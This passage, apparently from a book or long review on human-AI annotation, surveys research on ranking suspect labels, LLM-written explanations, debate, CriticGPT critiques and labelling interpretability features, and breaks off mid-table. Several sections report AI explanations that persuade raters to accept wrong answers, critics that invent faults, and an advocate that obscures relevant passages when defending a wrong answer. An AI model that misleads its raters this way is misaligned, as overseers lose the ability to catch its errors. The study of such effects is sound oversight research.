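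### How software ranks suspect labels

Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang described a widely used method, confident learning, in 2021. Suppose an archive has labelled its documents as letters or memos and wants to find the mistakes. It trains a classifier on four fifths of the documents and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeats this with a different fifth left out each time, until every document has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. This is necessary because a model trained on a mislabelled document could memorise the wrong label and reproduce it.

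The probabilities below are invented.

| Document | Existing label | Probability of "letter" | Probability of "memo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | letter | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | letter | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| D | letter | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| E | memo | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| F | memo | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| G | memo | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| H | memo | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The software next calculates a threshold for each label, which is the average probability the model gives that label in documents that already have it:

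tⱼ = (1 / nⱼ) Σ p(j | x), summed over the nⱼ documents x with label j

The threshold for "letter" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.65. The threshold for "memo" is 0.70. A document is a suspect if the model's probability for a label other than its current one reaches that label's threshold. Document D is a suspect because its probability of being a memo is 0.80. The model gives its highest probability for document H to "letter", but that probability is only 0.60, so H is not a suspect. Separate thresholds allow for models that are generally more confident about some labels than others.

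A real archive would have many suspect labels, and the software would sort them by the probability the model assigns to the existing label, lowest first. A person would then check from the top until time or money ran out. Document D might turn out to be a letter with an unusual layout. Its low probability means only that the model's prediction conflicts with the label, and the person has to decide which is wrong.

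To help with that decision, the archive could show the model's suggested label alone, the label with a reason for it, or neither.

### The Megagon experiment

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared these three options in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*. In their system, a large language model (LLM) writes a label and a reason for every item. A second model, the verifier, estimates how likely each label is to be correct, and people re-annotate the items with the lowest scores.

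According to the research laboratory Megagon Labs' account of the study, the verifier uses 150 signals. Seventy come from the text, such as its readability. Seven come from the label, including the language model's confidence in it. The other 73 come from the written reason, such as how well the reason alone supports the label. The verifier was better at identifying wrong labels than a common baseline that uses only the language model's confidence, when the team compared the 100, 200 and 300 labels that each method ranked as most likely wrong. An explanation can therefore be useful for ranking even if no annotator reads it.

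The human study tested whether people benefit from reading the language model's explanation. Crowd workers re-annotated items from two tasks with no assistance, with the model's label, or with its label and explanation. One task used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other was stance detection, deciding what position a text takes on a topic.

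On SNLI, people were more accurate with the label and explanation than with the label alone or with no assistance. On stance detection, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

The team then separated the items by whether the language model's label was right. When it was right, people became more accurate as they received more assistance. When it was wrong, seeing it made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference, though a small effect in either direction could have gone undetected. The explanations therefore helped people confirm correct labels but did not help them catch incorrect ones, which re-annotation is meant to do.

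The gain on correct labels is also hard to interpret, because anything that made people more willing to accept the model's label would have produced it. A placebo explanation, such as a fluent sentence that only restates the label, would have tested this.

The explanations improved labeling in only one of the experiment's two tasks, and they did not help on the items where the language model had made an error. Later papers do not always report these limits. *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025), for example, summarises the experiment as showing that explanations "significantly improved labeling performance", especially by identifying errors in the language model's output.

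### How the ranking changes the result

As with QED's linked phrases, whether the assistance helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong, and a verifier is meant to send people as many wrong labels as possible. Megagon Labs reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so this table uses invented accuracy figures that follow the same pattern.

| | No assistance | Label | Label and explanation |
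|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a right label | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Items with a wrong label | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| All items, if 10% of labels are wrong | 79.0% | 82.9% | 86.5% |
| All items, if 50% of labels are wrong | 75.0% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

If the experimenters pick items at random and 10% of the labels are wrong, showing the label and explanation together raises accuracy by 7.5 points. If a good verifier picks the items and half the labels are wrong, the same assistance lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, even though people respond to right and wrong labels exactly as before. The assistance lowers accuracy whenever more than 40% of the labels are wrong. Adding the explanation to the label still helps in both cases, because it raises accuracy by four points on right labels and doesn't lower it on wrong ones. Someone who compared only the last two columns would therefore recommend explanations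 even in the second case, where people would do better with no assistance.

Explanations help most with correct labels, which people rarely need to check if the ranking works well. A project that saw the Megagon pattern in its own data would do better to hide the model's least trusted labels and have people label those items from scratch.

SNLI adds another difficulty because a sentence pair can have more than one reasonable label. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used 500 pairs that four experts had labelled with written reasons. The experts gave reasons for an average of 1.76 of the three possible labels per pair. In a second round, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, and a label counted as an error only if the expert who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. An experiment that scores people against a single reference label will count some defensible answers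 as mistakes. An explanation can then appear to make people more accurate when it only leads them from one defensible answer to another.

Zuo and colleagues also asked four language models to explain every label they could reasonably justify, and allowed them to decline. Three of the models gave reasons for all three labels on essentially every pair, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per pair, so a plausible reason is weak evidence for a label in this task. When each model rated its own reasons one at a time, the average rating was between 0.71 and 0.85 out of 1. When it saw all its reasons for a pair together, the average fell to between 0.50 and 0.73. People might also become more critical if they saw reasons for competing labels side by side, but this experiment tested only models.

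### What the top of the list leaves out

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how many wrong labels such a ranking finds and misses in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to test image classifiers. People have relabelled all 50,000 photographs in its validation set, and 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the relabelling that Guo treats as the main reference.

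Guo's main concern was benchmarks that keep only the images that existing models get wrong. Builders assume that these images are hard, but a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. None of 66 classifiers predicted the existing label for 1,892 of the photographs, and 61% of those labels were wrong. Among the same number of photographs for which the classifiers gave the existing label the lowest average probability, 58% of the labels were wrong. Selecting images that every model gets wrong therefore found label errors about as well as ranking by average probability.

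An annotator can check that top group efficiently, because six in ten of its labels need correcting, compared with one in nine overall. But the group contains only about 21% of all wrong labels. This share is the group's error rate multiplied by the share of images selected and divided by the overall error rate (0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111). The last column of the table applies the same calculation to Guo's less strict selections.

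| Images selected for checking | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |
| Missed by a set of four models | 10.8% | 41% | 40% |
| Missed by one classifier | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |

A team that corrected the whole top group would still have wrong labels on about 9% of the other photographs. Even if it checked a quarter of the dataset, it would miss more than a third of the errors.

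The remaining errors also differ in kind, because the models' predictions conflict with the existing label at the top of the list but agree with it near the bottom. In 71% of the top group, at least one classifier had predicted something that was in the photograph, so its prediction could have helped an annotator find the right label. Near the bottom, if the existing label is wrong, an explanation of the prediction would give an annotator a reason to keep it. An experiment that uses only the top of the list therefore cannot show how annotators would do with explanations further down.

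### When the model learns the same mistakes

Cross-validation prevents a model from memorising the label of a particular document, but it does not help if the labellers kept making the same mistake. Suppose document E in the invented archive is really a letter, and the labellers called every letter on that department's stationery a memo. The model would learn from the other examples that this stationery indicates a memo and would give "memo" a probability of 0.95, which would put the wrong label at the bottom of the list.

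Errors of this kind may be common in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The collection's creators never published category definitions. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions, reviewed all 400,000 pages against them and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, which make up a sixteenth of the collection but have almost a fifth of its wrong labels.

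The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the labels in the collection's test set of 40,000 pages, so it disagrees with only 480. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the whole collection, there are about 4,200 errors. Even if the label were wrong in all 480 disagreements, the model would have reproduced almost nine tenths of the errors, and a list of its disagreements would not include them. Some might still rank fairly high if the model was less confident about them, but its predictions would give an annotator no reason to change the label.

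Larson and Leach describe two features of the collection that could lead a model to repeat labeling mistakes. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so if both copies have the same wrong label, the model can learn that label from the training copy and repeat it on the test copy. The pages also carry identification codes from the litigation, and a classifier that used only those codes chose the dataset's label 69% of the time.

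Explanations helped expose the second problem. Earlier researchers had examined explanations of document classifiers and noticed that the codes were often among the most influential features, but they did not investigate further. Larson and Leach tested the codes' influence by removing them, and a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy. Inspection had suggested a hypothesis to test, as the hunting-bow example did for the search engine, and here an experiment confirmed it.

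If errors are this frequent, people can find them without a ranking. A random sample of 100 documents labeled as letters would contain about 31 wrong labels, and a reviewer who read the documents together would probably notice what the mistakes had in common. But the reviewer would need a written definition of a letter, which RVL-CDIP lacked when it was labeled.

### Labels made without sight of model output

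Guo used two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether labels were correct, and counted an image as mislabelled only if both models judged its label wrong. On ImageNet photographs that groups of classifiers had failed to identify, the models found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they flagged were wrong. On randomly chosen photographs, those figures fell to 47% and 68%. Testing the models only on the top of the list would have considerably overstated how well they did on ordinary images.

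The drop was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of clear images of single objects that people selected from photographs an older classifier had failed to identify. No independent relabelling of ImageNet-A existed, so Guo asked one annotator to check 200 of the images. The annotator saw each image and its label, with written instructions but no model output, could decide on 140 images, and judged 14 of those labels wrong. The judges had found only one of those 14.

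If the annotator had seen the judges' verdicts, this failure might have been hard to detect. The verdicts on the other 13 images would have been that the labels were fine, and the annotator might have accepted some of them. Each wrong verdict the annotator accepted would then have counted as correct. This bias towards the model's output inflated GPT-4's scores in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on suggested labels. The same problem arises when researchers test whether explanations help annotators. If the people who made the reference labels saw the model's output, annotators who follow that output will look more accurate than they are.

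Guo's annotator was blind to the models but could see the label under review. On control images with known answers, the annotator missed four of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one. Bias towards the displayed label would produce this pattern, but hard images could too. The estimate for ImageNet-A is also rough, because it relies on one annotator and 60 of the 200 images were left undecided. Guo calculates that the true share of wrong labels could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of those 60 labels are wrong.

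In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text, then labelled blind, without seeing the model's answers. The blind round took about 50% longer, even though they had already practised the task, and agreement fell only slightly. The experiment was tiny, but the extra time is a realistic reason for projects to show annotators the model's labels. A project can limit the extra time by using blind labels only for the sample it needs to measure quality.

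### Colouring the uncertain boxes

Some aids direct attention to a possible mistake without giving a reason. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested one such aid on images from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. A detector had drawn a box around each car, pedestrian or other object it found, and participants adjusted the boxes to fit more tightly.

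The detector also estimated its uncertainty about the position of each of the four sides of a box. The software averaged the four estimates and coloured the whole border on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). Participants could therefore see which boxes to check but not which side was likely to be wrong.

The team recruited 120 people through Prolific and randomly assigned 60 to see the colours and 60 to see plain boxes. Each person reviewed 15 images, five from each of three difficulty levels. The team measured the quality of each box by dividing the area it shared with a reference box by the total area the two boxes covered, so identical boxes score 100%. Three members of the team had redrawn the reference boxes for all 97 images because KITTI's labels were imprecise.

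| Boxes | Average overlap with reference |
|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7% |
| Detector | 86.9% |
| People with plain boxes | 88.28% |
| People with coloured boxes | 88.98% |

People with plain boxes had improved on the detector by only about 1.4 percentage points, and the colours added another 0.70, about half as much again. Average time fell from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds per image, or 7.2%, which would save about 54 hours on 100,000 images.

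The evidence for some of these effects weakened under a stricter analysis. The team first tested only for an improvement, which makes statistical significance easier to reach than testing for a change in either direction. Those tests gave p-values of 0.015 for quality and 0.045 for time. In a two-sided test that accounted for differences between participants, the quality effect remained significant (p = 0.030), but the time saving did not (p = 0.086).

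The quality effect shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.136) after the team adjusted for how accurate the boxes were at the start. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues think the adjustment obscured the effect on images with few objects, where the colours helped little. But participants saw different random selections of images, so the adjustment also removes any advantage one group got from an easier selection, and 0.40 may be the fairer estimate. On the medium and difficult images alone, the colours improved quality by 0.55 points after the same adjustment and saved 2.37 seconds, and both effects were significant.

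Records of individual boxes show that people with plain boxes were less likely to change a box the more uncertain the detector was about it, so they tended to adjust the boxes that needed it least. People with coloured boxes were more likely to change the uncertain ones. This may be partly because their instructions told them to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes. A third group with randomly coloured borders would have shown whether the detector's estimates improved the work or whether colours and extra instructions just made people more careful.

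People who saw the colours changed fewer of the boxes marked as certain. That saves time if the detector's estimates are good, but a wrong box marked as certain is more likely to stay wrong, a risk that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues acknowledge. The method also can't draw attention to an object that has no box. The team added 430 boxes missing from KITTI's original labels, mostly for partly hidden or distant cars, but the quality score covered only objects that already had a box when participants saw the image.

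### Where to look and why

Several of the experiments suggest that showing annotators where to look may help more than giving them a reason. Coloured borders improved quality and speed, at least on harder images. Snapchat's moderators worked faster with tagged phrases but not with policy text, and most of the gain in Bono's phishing study came from the order of the queue. In the Megagon experiment, written reasons did not improve accuracy when the model was wrong.

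The difference may arise because a red border shows the annotator what to check without suggesting an answer, and they can compare the box with the car in a moment. A written reason takes time to read and supports a particular label, so it can make a mistake more convincing.

But these experiments used different tasks, and none compared a cue with a reason on the same items. The kind of difficulty probably matters more than the kind of aid. In a crowded street scene, people have to find the badly placed boxes before they can fix them, so a cue saves them a search. An SNLI item has only two short sentences, so there is little to search. If the annotator is unsure whether one sentence follows from the other, highlighting a word may not settle it, but a good reason might. The same is true of slang or a cultural reference that a moderator doesn't recognise. A fair test would give separate groups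 a cue, a reason, both, or neither, and would include tasks where errors are hard to find and tasks where the right label is hard to judge.

Neither approach helps reviewers find mistakes that the model makes with confidence, because a ranking puts them at the bottom and a coloured border marks them as safe. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest regularly asking reviewers to check some of the boxes marked as certain. The equivalent for a ranked list is to mix in labels drawn at random from further down, without telling reviewers which ones they are. In ImageNet, 200 labels drawn from outside the top 3.8% would include about 18 wrong ones, enough to show that the rest of the dataset still needed checking.

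## Explanations written by language models: help on right answers, persuasion on wrong ones

In the Megagon experiment, a language model's written explanations made people more accurate only when the model's label was right. Average accuracy can hide this pattern, because it rises even if people catch fewer of the model's errors, as long as their gains on correct labels are larger.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to entrance exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw an explanation in support of it.

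| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Answer and supporting explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would credit the explanation with a gain of 4.5 points. The whole gain came from the right answers, and people rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones. (The last column is not quite the average of the other two, apparently because the team calculated it from slightly fewer participants.)

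Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already found this effect with simpler explanations. They recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The comparison group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The others also saw highlighted phrases or, for the LSAT, reasons written by a person. No explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

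Bansal and colleagues also point out that in earlier studies with positive results, including the one on the fat content of meals, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, so those people could improve just by following it more often.

### Arguments for and against an answer

If a one-sided explanation persuades people too easily, adding the case against the answer might correct this. Palod and colleagues tested this idea in five conditions of 25 people each. The participants were high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but probably could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

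The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1. Besides the two groups in the table above, there were three others. One saw the model's raw chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, one saw a summary of that trace, and one saw arguments for and against the answer.

The team's main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

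With the supporting explanation, people accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. If they saw 100 of each, they would accept 132 answers, 58 of them wrong, so false trust is 58 / 132, or 43.9%.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
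| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' results do not support the claim in their abstract that the two-sided explanation was the only one that "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs". People who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate, and the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was just as wide. The trace led people to accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones, while the two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points. With only about 25 people per condition, a difference of that size could be chance.

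The paper also states that reasoning traces and supporting explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the table shows that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. The team attributes this to participants' limited knowledge, but all five groups had that limitation. Only the supporting explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, by four points.

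False trust ignores right answers that people reject, so a person who accepted one right answer and rejected everything else would have no false trust. False trust and accuracy both depend on how often the AI is wrong. If 90% of the answers were right and people accepted answers at the rates in the table, accuracy would be 72% with the trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice where the AI is often wrong or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

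People rated the supporting explanation as helpful for 83% of answers and the trace for 57%. But an unhelpful trace could be a useful warning, and a polished explanation written after the answer removes that warning. When people found a trace unhelpful, they usually rejected the answer, and they judged 67% of those answers correctly, compared with 56% when they found it helpful.

Arguments can also blur a distinction that people already see clearly. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), participants rated answers to 100 commonsense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. The argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms, but this gives no evidence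 that the person in the question does.

The table gives average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every combination of arguments, including both sides together, narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. The same happened on the 50 general-knowledge questions, where the gap fell from 1.94 without arguments to 1.46 with both. Arguments in favour even lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that something obvious is plausible makes people wonder whether it is less certain than they thought. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which could explain some of the change.

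A debate is a longer version of the two-sided explanation, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading. Those who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who had a single AI advocate went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

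The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. With about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, before any discussion with other participants. This rise was not significant after the team corrected for multiple tests, but it makes a benefit from debate more likely.

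### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for written explanations. The team gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. In the table below, "recovery" means that a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

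| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations followed good advice more often and recovered from bad advice more often. Explanations that merely persuaded would have raised agreement with the AI and lowered recovery. The students with explanations were also the only group more accurate than the AI. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

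The team's other task used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. Participants without AI solved 24.6% of them. Those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no form of explanation significantly improved on the answer alone. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities for each option, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

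In a smaller experiment, 27 students attempted each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because readers have to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture. The tasks also used different models. An older one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained the puzzles, and the researchers had to tell it how many shapes some of them contained. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

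The instructions to the models also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the choice it thought best. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each of the four choices and how it related to the argument, so a student who doubted the AI's answer also had a short analysis of the right one. This may explain much of the higher recovery rate. The team could test this by showing students only the explanation of the AI's chosen answer.

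### Critiques for people who rate AI answers

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so training can reward mistakes that raters miss. One response is to give raters a critique, a list of possible faults in the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write such critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this work and a later study of computer code showed that critiques help people find flaws, but the models that write them can invent problems.

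The later study is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote a passage of an answer and describe what was wrong with it. To get training examples with known faults, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code and describe each one.

Other contractors then reviewed code with or without CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Those who had the comments wrote more thorough reviews but also reported more trivial or imaginary faults. They reported fewer such faults than CriticGPT did alone, so they evidently removed some of the ones it had raised. Their reviews were not more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

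McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, which probably had more faults to begin with. Some contractors may also have accepted faults that weren't real. Having a second group review the same flagged answers without critiques would have separated the effect of the critiques from CriticGPT's skill at choosing answers.

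Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice to measure how often raters accept them. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first on their own and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The team had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off, which an expert could disprove by watching the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. The team used a consensus of the experts' unaided scores as a reference free of the AI's influence.

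In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, but more than half of the annotators had not answered the survey about their attitudes.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output help raters check facts. Their AI searches the web for evidence about a sentence, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

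The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. It got only 60.5% of these right, while a majority vote of raters got 71.3% right. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tested nine kinds of assistance on the less certain sentences and compared each with no assistance. A separate group of about 72 raters worked in each condition. The table shows how accuracy changed with some kinds of assistance, and "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

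| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Verdict | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Two cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

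Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The full output helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On sentences where the AI is nearly always right, the full output might have improved accuracy more than quotations alone.

The two opposing cases in the last row contained the same kinds of material as the full output. They prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored them. This result differs from the debate results of Carro and colleagues, perhaps because the raters in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web themselves and needed either argument less.

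Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with quotations and combined them with the AI's confident verdicts. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings in that comparison came from the first round of the study, and raters were improving with practice. By the final round, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. Practice could therefore account for half or more of the two-point gain.

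By that final round, quotations no longer helped, and the full output with confidence scores made raters significantly less accurate. An organisation that tested assistance on new staff could keep using it long after it had stopped helping.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people divide their attention between an explanation and the evidence. They gave 208 people an AI's verdict and certainty on eight claims, with two source documents they could click to open. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

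People relied on 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. But 83% of those without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Explanations therefore reduced checking without significantly increasing reliance on wrong verdicts. This could save effort, but it would be risky with an AI whose explanations misrepresent its sources.

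Everyone in this study could open the documents, so the study does not measure how much access to them improved decisions. In a trial run, participants had to decide whether the claim was true, which they could do from the documents alone. The team changed the task after these participants spent their time reading and paid little attention to the AI.

### What a reader can check

Jain and colleagues came closest to comparing a pointer with an argument on the same items, and the pointer did better on the sentences that most needed checking. A quotation lets a rater compare a sentence with a source, which is quicker than researching the claim from scratch. Contractors can likewise run a line of code flagged as faulty in a critique. Checking the AI's hint takes less skill or time than doing the whole task, and a person who checks a false alarm loses a few minutes but does not have to accept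 a wrong answer.

The students who judged exam answers in Palod's experiment had no such shortcut. They would have needed much of the knowledge required to solve a physics problem to test an argument about it, so they had to judge the argument by how convincing it sounded. Palta's commonsense arguments were impossible to check because nobody could find out whether the imaginary person shared a bedroom.

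But an argument can be as easy to check as a source. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check ChatGPT-5's comment on an answer choice against the passage. This may be why arguments worked so well there, which suggests that a written explanation is worth showing when its claims refer to something the annotator can see.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give a measure of whether a justification helps people judge an answer. They first record whether a rater judges the answer correctly without the justification, then sort answers into four groups and average the rater's accuracy with the justification across them:

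v = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Here *a* is the rater's accuracy on wrong answers they had accepted, and *b* is their accuracy on wrong answers they had rejected. For right answers, *c* is their accuracy on those they had rejected, and *d* on those they had accepted. A rater who now accepts every answer scores 0 on *a* and *b* and 1 on *c* and *d*, for an average of 0.5, however often the model is right. Unlike false trust, this measure also penalises rejecting right answers.

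In the team's human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the model's working and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Language models that had to judge the same answers without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working. The models had more to gain because, unlike the students, they could not work the problems out themselves. Researchers who used these models in place of people would have wrongly concluded that the working helped the students.

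The team therefore let the models reason before judging an answer shown on its own, which brought their judgments closer to the students', and used them as raters in its larger tests. Outside information helped these raters catch errors, but rewriting justifications in a different style or adding better-calibrated expressions of confidence did not. For maths, the team had a model compare its working with other attempts at the same problem and point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the team added the results of a fact check. Human raters have yet to try either method, but the results fit those from fact-checking, where raters gained most from information they did not already have.

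Evidence can also mislead, because the model selects which evidence to show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which a single AI or human advocate sometimes had to defend a wrong answer. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the advocate obscured the relevant passages. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that each quotation was genuine but warned raters that it might be irrelevant or come from a poor source. Raters may not be good at noticing these problems. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

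## Naming a model's internal features from their top-ranked examples

In the fact-checking experiment, a quotation could mislead raters because a model had selected it. Researchers who study the inside of a model take a similar risk when they rely on top-ranked examples as evidence.

Annotators start with one internal component, such as a neuron, which produces a number called an *activation* for each text or image the model processes. They rank thousands of texts by activation, read the top of the list and write a label for what those texts have in common, such as "legal disclaimers". In the earlier cases, each item in a ranked list came with an explanation. Here the list itself is the explanation, and the label is a claim that the component detects legal disclaimers. A wrong label can mislead anyone who later uses it to explain the model's behaviour.

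A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few of them at a time. This limit encourages each feature to represent one thing, which should make it easier to name.

### A feature broader than its top ten

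Suppose a feature activates on 400 of 10,000 news articles. The ten articles with the highest activations are all about volcanic eruptions, so an annotator labels the feature "volcanic eruptions". The table shows what the annotator would have found by reading all 10,000 articles. All the figures are invented.

| Activation | Articles | About eruptions | About any natural disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
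| Strong | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 120 | 42 | 114 |
| Weak | 240 | 10 | 206 |
| None | 9,600 | 10 | 240 |

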